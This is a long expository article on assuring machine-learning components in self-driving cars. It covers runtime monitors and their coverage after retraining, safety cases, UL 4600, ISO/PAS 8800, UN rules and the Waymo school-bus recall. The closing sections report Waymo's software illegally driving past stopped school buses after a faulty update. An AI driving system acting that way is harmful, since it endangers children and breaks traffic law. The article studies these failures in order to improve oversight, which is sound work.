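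To keep errors within the chosen limit, a less accurate network raises more alarms. On the traffic signs, the network alone was wrong about 3.5% of the test images. With a limit of 1%, the monitor excluded the correct label for 1.1% of images and raised an alarm for 3.5% because several labels remained. A limit of 2% reduced these alarms to 0.2% but raised errors to 2%. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also tested a less accurate network that steers a small robot along a wall. With a limit of 1%, 63% of its inputs produced alarms.

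These figures only approximate miss and false-alarm rates, since some of the alarms were justified. They also come from single images, and a car processes many every second. At ten a second, alarms on 3.5% of images would average about one every three seconds.

### When the guarantee weakens

The ranking argument fails when the road no longer resembles the calibration images. Suppose snow makes pedestrians look so unusual that the correct label falls among the worst-fitting 2% for one image in ten. The actual error rate is then 10%, although the monitor is set to allow only 2%. For some of these images the monitor will rule out every label, which at least gives a warning. For others the only label left will be wrong, and the monitor will accept it.

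Video causes a similar problem, because a detector that misclassifies a pedestrian in one frame will probably do so again in the next. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, report that the method works less well on sequences, partly because one frame may not contain enough information. They suggest taking more sensor readings until a single label remains.

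Retraining breaks the guarantee even if the road stays the same, because the scores depend on the network's internal representation of each image, which retraining changes. Engineers have to recalculate the calibration scores for every release, using images that the new version hasn't trained on. If they have added the old calibration images to the training data, they need new ones.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average. A detector could be wrong on 1% of images in clear weather and 21% in heavy rain, and still meet a 2% limit if 5% of the images were taken in heavy rain. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. They report that this revealed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. But three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations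 and ten give 1,024, so there is soon little data for each.

The car can also measure the conditions directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a system for automated valet parking. It combines measurements of light, fog and rain with the detector's own uncertainty to estimate how likely the detector is to be right. This could reveal a problem even when the detector is wrong and reports little uncertainty, but only for conditions the engineers thought to include.

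*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to safety proofs. A separate monitor estimates confidence in each assumption behind a proof, and the system combines the estimates. If the monitors gave 95% confidence in a car's estimate of the road's grip and 90% in its distance measurements, the simplest method, multiplying the two, would give about 86% confidence that the proof applied. That calculation treats the two assumptions as independent, although rain could undermine both. The tests used a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle, so they don't show how well the method works in traffic.

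*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) points out that even an ideal monitor may misjudge the risk, because it has only observations, not the true state of the world.

### After an alarm

Like the Simplex switch, any monitor must act before the safety margin runs out, allowing for delays in the sensors, computers and brakes, as *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses.

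Braking for a false alarm in traffic can cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore judges a monitor both by the safety it adds and by how often it interrupts perception that was working. Ruchkin and colleagues, by contrast, treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe.

False alarms can greatly outnumber real ones even when a monitor is accurate. Suppose a detector makes dangerous errors on 100 of a million images, and a monitor catches 90 of them but raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other images, or about 5,000 times. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real, so a car that made an emergency stop for each would be unusable and probably dangerous.

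A milder response is often safer at first. The car can check again with the next few images or another sensor, although at 50 km/h it travels 7 metres during half a second of checking. It can also release the throttle, as Synergistic Simplex does, or slow to a speed that suits what it can still detect.

If the alarm persists, the car may need to stop, and a hard shoulder is usually safer than a live motorway lane. Boursinos and Koutsoukos assumed that a human would intervene when several labels remained. A driverless car needs a different response, because remote assistance is too slow for an emergency.

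### When a better driver made the car less safe

A monitor seems to remove the need to drive enormous distances to prove that a car is safe. Suppose the target is one crash per million kilometres. If the monitor prevents 99% of crashes, the driving software can make one mistake that would cause a crash every 10,000 kilometres and still meet the target. Engineers could measure the two rates separately with much less testing. After a software update, they would need to measure only the software again.

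Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory", because a monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevents, depends on which mistakes the software makes. They tested this in CARLA with a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training and paired each with the same monitor, which used lidar and no machine learning. The monitor tracked obstacles and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop safely.

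Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, each with its own route, with four levels of traffic (normal, twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, and twice as many of both) and four random variations. A run without the monitor ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. If it crashed, the team replayed the run with the monitor and let it brake during the last two seconds before the crash, to see whether it could have prevented it.

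With twice as many vehicles, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The last column is the crash rate without the monitor multiplied by the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent. At stage 2, this is 0.69 × 0.25, or 0.1725 crashes per kilometre. At stage 5, it is 0.51 × 0.40, or 0.204. The network alone crashed 26% less often at stage 5 than at stage 2, but the car with both network and monitor crashed 18% more often. To keep the car as safe as it was at stage 2, the monitor would have needed to prevent at least 66% of the crashes at stage 5.

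The complete car was also worse at stage 5 than at stage 2 at the other three levels of traffic, by 4% to 14%. An engineer who had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it stayed the same would have underestimated the average crash rate at stage 5 by 39%. Still, the complete car crashed less often at stage 5 than at stage 1 at every level of traffic.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of easy crashes and 10% of hard ones:

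| Version | Easy | Hard | Coverage | Crashes that still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| New, with fewer easy crashes | 40 | 20 | 63% | 22 |
| New, with fewer easy and more hard crashes | 40 | 30 | 56% | 31 |

In the second row, coverage falls only because the software has learned to avoid crashes that the monitor would mostly have prevented. The car is still safer than before. In the third row, the car becomes less safe because the new software also makes more mistakes that the monitor can't correct, which can happen after retraining.

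### What the experiment can support

The fall in coverage, between 14 and 19 percentage points at all four levels of traffic, is more certain than the increase in crashes. Each version had 600 runs at each level, and a run ended at the first crash, so the 18% increase comes from comparing at most 150 crashes with at most 240. Chance could produce a difference of that size, although crashes increased at every level, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

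The simulated car also drove far worse than any car on public roads. Even the best version would have crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues say their figures don't apply to real vehicles and don't show whether the effect is common or rare. They present the experiment as proof that the effect can happen, which is enough to reject a safety case that assumes it is impossible.

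The test favoured the monitor in one respect. The monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, because its false alarms had no effect on the car. With twice as many vehicles, false alarms occurred in 0.4% of safe simulation steps at stage 1 and 0.8% at stage 5. At ten steps a second, that is one every 25 seconds on average at stage 1 and one every 12 or 13 seconds at stage 5. On a real road, some of the braking triggered by false alarms could have caused rear-end crashes.

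In another respect, monitoring may have been harder in the test than it would be in a real car. A single network handled everything from images to steering, so the monitor could respond only to the car's movements. In a car with separate perception and planning, monitors could check each stage and might catch mistakes earlier. Their coverage would still depend on which mistakes the software made.

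Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the software and monitor together after every change. This takes much more work than testing them separately. To measure a coverage of about 75% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a team needs about 290 situations in which the software would have crashed the car. If a mature car met one such situation every 100,000 miles, the team would need 29 million miles of ordinary driving. Waymo's fleet would take more than seven weeks to drive that far at its early 2026 rate. Developers who release updates more often than that would have to find most of these situations in simulation.

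They also need to be careful about how they use the monitor's alarms. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether adding the situations that trigger alarms to the training data, an obvious way to improve the software, would reduce the monitor's coverage further. The added data would teach the software to avoid dangers the monitor already detects, but provide no examples of those the monitor misses.

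## From 2018: safety cases and rules for cars that change after approval

A developer who tests the driving software and its monitor together after every change learns how the new version performs in those tests. But the change may also affect older evidence, such as the hazard analysis, the training images and the track trials. A safety case connects each piece of evidence to a claim about the car. A record showing that engineers followed an approved process lacks those connections, so it is little help in judging how a change affects the older evidence.

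A team that relies on its process might report that it reviewed all the code and ran every required test. In a safety case, the same team might claim that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop from 50 km/h. It would cite the tests that support this claim and state that it assumes a clean camera lens. A reader can then see what would refute the claim, such as the car first detecting a pedestrian at 15 metres, or a lens that is often dirty.

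Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and air traffic control. In 2018 the University of York began a research programme with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, on how to do the same for autonomous systems. York's method for learned components is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS and applies them to a road-sign detector.

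### A safety case for one pedestrian detector

The same stages work for a pedestrian detector. The figures in this example are invented.

Engineers begin with scoping, in which they define the detector's role in the car and where the car will drive. Here, the detector uses a camera to find pedestrians in a named district, by day and under street lights, while the car travels at up to 50 km/h. A lidar may detect pedestrians the camera misses. The team needs this context because the same error can be harmless in one car and deadly in another.

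The engineers then use the requirement for the car to set one for the detector. The car needs 23 metres to stop, and they want it to detect pedestrians from 30 metres away. The car covers the extra 7 metres in half a second, and the camera takes five images in that time. Taking the lidar into account, they decide that the detector may miss a pedestrian in all five images in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters.

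If misses in successive images were independent, a detector that missed a quarter of images would barely meet this requirement, since 0.25⁵ is about 0.001. But misses tend to come in runs, so the team writes the requirement for whole encounters rather than single images. The team also limits errors in position. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a sign correctly but fails to detect that the sign applies only to traffic leaving the motorway, and stops on the main carriageway.

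| Stage | Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The team has identified how the detector could contribute to a collision. | Hazard analysis of the whole car | A near miss with a cause that isn't on the list |
| Requirements | If the detector meets its requirement, the car can stop in time. | Stopping calculations and track tests | Brakes that respond more slowly than assumed |
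| Data | The images represent the district's pedestrians and conditions. | Counts by type of person, light and weather, and checks on the labels | A common kind of pedestrian who appears in few images |
| Learning | The team chose a suitable network and trained it properly. | Records of the designs it tried and their results | Good results only on the training images |
| Verification | The detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. | 3,000 new recorded encounters with no misses | Frequent misses in one condition, such as heavy rain |
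| Deployment | The detector works as well in the car as it did in the laboratory. | Tests with the car's own camera and computer | Images that reach the detector late |

By the 3/*p* rule used earlier for test mileage, 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to support the claim, but only on average. If 150 of them took place in heavy rain, those 150 show with 95% confidence only that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 50 in such weather. The team would have to record more encounters in heavy rain or keep the car off the road in those conditions.

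York also supplies templates for the arguments, with blanks for the details of each system. The templates save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. AMLAS is mainly for networks that developers train offline on labelled examples, so it doesn't solve the problem of online learning.

### Which evidence survives retraining

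Suppose the city now allows electric scooters, and the developer wants to retrain the detector because it often misses their riders. Under current practice, the developer would have to repeat the whole AMLAS process, because nobody can predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a network. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes repeating only the parts that the change affects.

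Their process starts before the system goes into service. Engineers search the safety case for assumptions that could become false and build monitors for them. In one example, engineers accept a classifier that is right 87% of the time because the system meets the relevant object only about once in ten hours, which implies an error about every 77 hours. If the object started to appear every hour, the classifier would make an error about every 8 hours, so a monitor counts how often the object appears.

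Nobody labels the images a car records on the road, so some monitors check the detector's output for implausible results. If the detector reports a 30 mph sign while GPS shows the car on a British motorway, the detection is probably wrong. The detector has probably missed a pedestrian who disappears between one image and the next.

When a monitor raises an alarm, engineers decide how it affects the safety case. They might keep the cars away from streets with many scooters, which needs no retraining, or collect images of riders and retrain only some of the network's layers. Picardi and colleagues say that no guidance yet exists on choosing between such options.

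The table applies their idea to the scooter example:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Still valid for pedestrians. Engineers add collisions with riders. |
| Stopping calculations | Still valid for pedestrians. Riders need their own. |
| Old training images | Still usable, once the team has corrected the labels of any riders in them. |
| Records of the training | Describe the old network. The team needs new ones. |
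| 3,000 recorded encounters | The recordings are still usable, but the results aren't. The team reruns the test. |
| Tests of the camera and computer | Still valid if the new network runs just as fast. |
| Monitors | The team checks their settings and adds new ones for riders. |

Riders need a separate calculation because they move faster than pedestrians. In the 2.8 seconds the car takes to stop, a pedestrian covers about 4 metres and a rider at 25 km/h covers nearly 20. The detector therefore has to find riders much further to the side of the road.

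Recording the encounters took the most work, so rerunning them takes far less than starting again. But the team can't skip the rerun just because most of the layers are fixed. The retrained layers classify the output of the fixed ones, and they may now misclassify a person with a pushchair as a scooter rider. Even the planner that Li and colleagues updated only through small added layers failed a scenario it had passed before.

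The recordings also become less useful as the team reuses them. If the team keeps adjusting the network until it passes the same 3,000 encounters, the network will end up suited to those specific encounters. Each release therefore needs some new recorded encounters.

Transfer assurance is still a proposal. Picardi and colleagues did not test it on a retrained network, and they did not yet have a method for assuring one that was only partly retrained.

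### UL 4600: a claim that the fleet keeps testing

UL 4600 is a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, published it in April 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance. It also requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement taken in service and compared with a threshold to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

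The claim for the pedestrian detector is that in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 it misses a pedestrian the whole way from 30 to 23 metres. The car can't count these misses as they happen. But if the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, software can check the lidar recording and log a late detection if she was already in view at 30 metres. If neither the detector nor the lidar ever picks her up, nothing is logged, so the true miss rate may be higher than measured.

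Suppose the fleet has 20,000 such encounters a week. The claim then allows fewer than 20 late detections a week, and the average so far has been 8. Chance alone would set off an alarm at 20 only about once in 4,000 weeks.

If an update doubled the average to 16, the claim would still be true, but the detector would be worse. With a threshold of 20, the alarm would take about five weeks on average. With a threshold of 15, it would usually come within two weeks, but there would also be about one false alarm a year. The team could use both, starting an investigation at 15 and restricting the cars at 20.

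The restriction might be a limit of 30 km/h wherever there are pedestrians, since the car can stop within ten metres from that speed. If the rise followed an update, the team might also go back to the previous version. The team then has to find out whether the detector has become worse, the streets have changed or the measurement is wrong, and correct the safety case as well as the software. It should set the threshold and the response in advance, because a company whose cars have just breached a threshold has a strong incentive to raise it.

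Late detections can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but only if they are related to crashes. The European Commission tested two other possible warning signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October 2026 summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, choosing by distance would correctly identify the crash 88% of the time and choosing by time 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The recordings came from human drivers, so the same measurements may predict a self-driving car's crashes less well.

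### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle, while ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components inside it. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which addresses harm that occurs without a system fault, and calls for developers to produce an assurance argument for the AI system.

Its most useful addition is to treat data as something that engineers specify, analyse and maintain. The developer states what the images must contain, works out how gaps or wrong labels could lead to harm, and rechecks the images when conditions change. The missing scooter riders would then be a defect in the data, which engineers would trace to a hazard and correct as they would a coding error. The specification also covers monitoring in service, but it doesn't set a required accuracy for pedestrian detectors.

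### Safety cases that update with the evidence

A safety case for a whole car may contain hundreds of claims, and a fleet produces new evidence every day. In a dynamic assurance case, software connects the claims to this evidence and revises the claims as the evidence changes. Denney, Pai and Habli called for such safety cases in 2015 but, as Picardi and colleagues note, did not work out how to make them for learned components.

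Software is already good at the arithmetic. Asaadi and colleagues studied a taxiing aircraft that could recalculate the probability of staying near the centreline with each new image. Software can also trace dependencies. If a monitor finds a dirty lens on one trip in ten, a program can list all the claims that assume a clean lens and mark them as doubtful.

Deciding whether the remaining evidence is good enough is harder to automate. Picardi and colleagues expect people to do it, because it requires understanding why the team built the monitor and what role the assumption plays in the argument. Researchers have also used large language models to fill in argument templates and to suggest objections the argument's writers missed. A correct objection is useful even if many of the others are wrong. A draft argument needs more care, because a model can write a persuasive argument for a false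 claim.

These limits suggest giving software more freedom to impose restrictions on a car than to lift them. A program could lower the car's speed limit as soon as an assumption failed, but only a person could raise it again. The program's mistakes would then usually cause delay rather than danger, though a restriction can be risky if it makes a car stop in fast traffic.

### Getting approval for an update

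Changes made after approval are also a problem for regulators that approve vehicles before sale, because a certificate describes the vehicle as it was when they examined it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for how carmakers update software. An authority first audits the carmaker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate for that system, which lasts up to three years.

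For each update, the carmaker must then work out and record whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If the update changes only the music player, the carmaker can send it out. If it might affect approved steering or braking, the carmaker must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. If the installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the old version or remain in a safe state.

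The carmaker therefore makes the first decision, which is much harder for a retrained detector than for a music player. An update meant to help with scooters might also change how the car responds to pedestrians. In June 2024 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum recommended that AI updates should not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*. The developer has to test the new version before it can know whether a change is significant. Average accuracy may hardly change even when the car starts to fail in situations it used to handle.

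### The UN rules on automated driving

The rules the forum adopted in June 2026 come in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

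Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on tests with fixed pass marks. Japan's representative made this point to the forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, confirms that the draft contained no numerical performance requirements. The draft did include general ones, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision.

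For the pedestrian detector, auditors would examine how the manufacturer finds hazards and decides when to act on them, from development until the cars leave service. The authority would assess the safety case, including whether the simulator used to produce some of its evidence was realistic enough, and could run its own tests. Once the cars were in use, the manufacturer would have to monitor them, investigate safety problems, report them to the authority and use what it learned to revise its list of hazards.

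The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the draft but objected to much of its detail. The draft would make an injury reportable if the person needed "medical attention", which the alliance says could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also warned that extensive documentation could "freeze specifications" and slow releases. The wording on injuries would be easy to fix. Slower releases are a real drawback, but some delay is unavoidable if someone is to check a release before it reaches the public.

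Regulators are still working out how the rules should handle cars that change after approval. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of their plans for a second phase lists "software parameter adaptation", system updates and end-to-end AI among the open items. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Official guidance on interpreting the first version is also unfinished, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*.

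"Software parameter adaptation" could include online learning, so developers have little reason to assume that the first version gives them general permission for it. In its 2024 guidance, the forum also says that developers should validate AI systems before deployment. They can do this when they retrain a system and then release it, but not with online learning. It remains unclear how large a change should trigger a new assessment by the authority.

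In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, training, testing and control of changes. One stated benefit is that authorities would not need to repeat the approval for model updates. This would suit a company that releases new software every few weeks, because a full review could take longer. But it would also bring back the weakness of relying on process, since a well-run company can still train a version that is worse than the last. The proposal would be safer if the company also had to give the authority test results and safety performance indicators for each release.

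### The United States

The United States relies on self-certification by manufacturers and later recalls, and no federal rule requires a safety case for an automated driving system or approval before an update. The country took part in the UN work and is expected to consider adopting the global regulation, but Sidley thought it "almost certainly" would not copy the text into its own rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points to a legal obstacle, because federal vehicle standards must set objective requirements for a vehicle's performance and a safety case is a document. NHTSA has also withdrawn its plan for a voluntary oversight programme called AV STEP, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July 2026 the agency began consulting on new voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and on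 monitoring after deployment. Comments are due to close in July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

People who write a safety case know from the start what it has to conclude. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that this encourages them to look for evidence that the system is safe, when they should be looking for ways it could be unsafe.

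The best-known example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, had treated the work as a paperwork exercise, and had left many hazards unresolved.

Supporters of safety cases reply that the people who write them can be required to search for objections, called defeaters, and to record how they answered each one. This helps only if someone has a reason to look hard. An independent reviewer might have one, and the UN draft calls for such a reviewer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants companies to be allowed to use their own staff who are separate enough from the development team. Internal reviewers know the system better and can see confidential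 data, but they work for a company that wants to launch its product.

Safety performance indicators are a stronger reply, because they use data from the road, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to look for problems. If the company claims its cars will have fewer than 20 late detections a week and they record 35, the claim is false, however persuasive the argument for it was. But indicators test only the claims that someone thought to measure, so they can't replace a reviewer who asks what is missing. They also give results only after the cars are in service.

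### Who gets to read the case

Few people outside a developer and its regulator see a complete safety case. The Dutch authority, for example, reviewed Tesla's Full Self-Driving in secret. Some developers publish the structure of their safety cases, but outsiders can't check the claims without the evidence.

The carmakers' alliance fears that competitors could learn from a published safety case, which describes design choices and test methods that took years to develop. It also worries that lawyers could use a company's frank internal analysis against it in court, which might discourage engineers from writing down their doubts. It accepts that companies could publish redacted versions where appropriate.

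The alliance itself says that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN draft expects. If that is true, it weakens the usual reply to critics, that the regulator reads the case on the public's behalf, and makes outside experts more necessary. A company could publish its claims, indicators and thresholds, along with the results for each software version, without revealing how its detector works. This would let outside experts do part of the work. They could see when the company had missed its own targets, though they still couldn't tell whether it had measured the right things accurately.

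## From 2020: fleets that are retrained and updated in service

The developer is the first to judge whether a new version of the software is safe enough to release, whatever a regulator has approved. Waymo has made that judgement many times since October 2020, when it opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public. Some of its releases had serious faults. US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects with a chronology, so outsiders can follow much of what happened day by day.

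### From an event on the road to a new version

The cycle usually starts when a car handles a situation badly. Suppose a car stops for a school bus and then drives past it while children are still getting off. In the United States, drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car logs its sensor data and the software's decisions, but a fleet records far more than people can review, so software picks out events such as hard braking, contact with an object or a request for remote assistance. A car that passes a bus smoothly may trigger none of these, and the developer may learn of the mistake only if a witness reports it.

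People then label the recording, often with help from software, marking the bus, the children and the position of the stop arm. These labels serve as the correct answers in training, so labelling a half-folded arm as folded may teach the network to leave too early. Engineers add the labelled examples to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining may damage something that used to work, as happened to the planners that Li and colleagues retrained.

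The first tests of the new version use recordings. In a simple replay, the bus and the children do what they did on the day. This stops being realistic when the new software acts differently from the old, because a child in a recording can't step back from a car that has pulled forward. A simulator can make the other road users react, but its results then depend on how closely these simulated road users resemble real people. Both kinds of test also miss any failure they don't measure, so a car that drives past the bus without touching anyone will pass a test that only counts collisions.

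In a silent trial, the new version runs on a car's computer and receives live sensor data while the old version or a person drives. Engineers look for moments when the new version would have acted differently. If it would have pulled away from a bus while the old version waited, engineers can see the disagreement in the log, but not what would have happened next. City driving also produces many harmless disagreements, and engineers may overlook the one that matters. The season also matters, since a trial in July will encounter very few school buses.

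### The release decision

Waymo has published the framework it uses to approve releases. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviews evidence about the vehicle, the software's driving and how the service is run, for a particular operational design domain. Waymo approves a deployment only if it finds no unreasonable risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) proposes criteria for approving each new software release, based on Waymo's experience. Neither paper reduces the decision to a single score, so approval also depends on the reviewers' judgement.

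One of the best-documented criteria concerns collision avoidance. Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes simulated emergencies that another road user causes, for example by pulling out in front of the car. Waymo compares its software's collisions and serious injuries with those of a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. The comparison is demanding because many real drivers are tired or distracted, but it can't show whether the car breaks traffic laws when nobody else has done anything wrong. Waymo's other criteria might catch such violations, so this test's limits alone don't explain why a faulty release got through.

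After approval, the company sends the new version to a few cars and then gradually to the rest. This staged rollout limits the harm from faults that appear quickly, but it is much less likely to reveal rare ones, as the school bus case shows.

In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation*, the document that opened the agency's school bus inquiry. Waymo later connected 12 traffic citations to the faulty release, which had been in wide use for about eight and a half weeks when police or schools issued the last of them, or roughly one citation for every 1.4 million miles. If Waymo had limited the release to a tenth of its fleet for two weeks, those cars would have driven 400,000 miles and had about a 75% chance of receiving no citations. Some violations led to no citation, but even if there were four violations for every citation,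 the chance of seeing no violations would still have been about one in three.

Developers continue to monitor vehicles in the field after the rollout is complete, and use the results in the next cycle. This monitoring works best for events that the car itself can recognise, and for the rest the developer needs information from elsewhere. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that in Austin, some of this information came from cameras that the school district had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally.

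### The release of 20 August 2025

Waymo's cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software determined that a car might be blocking one, it could move the car. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

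The dates below come mainly from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the notice it filed with NHTSA.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely. |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds before the stop arm has folded. |
| 25 September | First of the 12 related citations |
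| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and develop a change. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the change as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix, which has already passed its tests, on all affected cars in stages. |
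| 14 November | Last of the 12 related citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report, covering 3,067 vehicles. |

The hotfix made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. It also made other improvements to the cars' behavior around school buses.

According to Waymo, the feature for priority vehicles had been present before August without causing this behaviour. The new predictions may have been better in most situations. The danger came from using the two together, so testing the new prediction method by itself might not have revealed it. Engineers following ISO 26262 would have traced the change to everything that depends on it, and their list would have included this feature. But almost every decision in a self-driving car depends on prediction, so the list would have been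 very long, and the engineers couldn't have told from it which decisions would change.

Waymo describes the August change as a change in method, so it may have involved more than retraining. But retraining alone can cause the same kind of fault, because any change in a network's predictions can affect older software that uses them.

A monitor designed to prevent collisions would probably not have helped either, since Waymo reports no collisions from this behaviour. The cars were breaking the law in a way that made a collision more likely, and Tsai and Hariri found that this kind of monitor can miss such behaviour. Waymo's low overall crash rate also would not have revealed the problem.

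The fault may have been harder to find because testing for a release dated 20 August would probably have taken place largely during the summer holidays, when few school buses were running. Once schools had reopened and the release was in wide use, Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event within about a week. Waymo then took 38 days to decide on a hotfix and another 18 to finish installing it. That is fast for a conventional recall, but the cars carried passengers on school days throughout this period.

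The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) counts six incidents in that city "since May". Waymo says this behaviour first appeared with the August release, so any of the six that happened earlier must have had another cause.

### Violations after the fix

On 24 November, a week after Waymo had finished installing the hotfix, an NHTSA official wrote to the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether Waymo had a suitable fix, whether it planned a recall, and whether it would stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal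 school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since the previous May. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons.

The best-documented incident happened at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it, partly from video. A school bus had stopped on an Austin street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

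The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another human driver passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

In the behaviour described in the recall report, the software determined that the car was in the way and moved it. In January, however, the car stopped, requested help and continued only after receiving a wrong answer. The November hotfix could therefore have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation. Remote assistance is meant to help when the software is uncertain, but here it appears to have led the car to abandon a cautious stop and proceed dangerously.

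As a safeguard, the software could act on "Yes" at once but require a second agent to confirm "No", because a wrong "Yes" would only delay the car briefly, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. This would help less if both agents saw the same blurred video, because they might make the same mistake.

### Which causes are known

NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later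 incidents.

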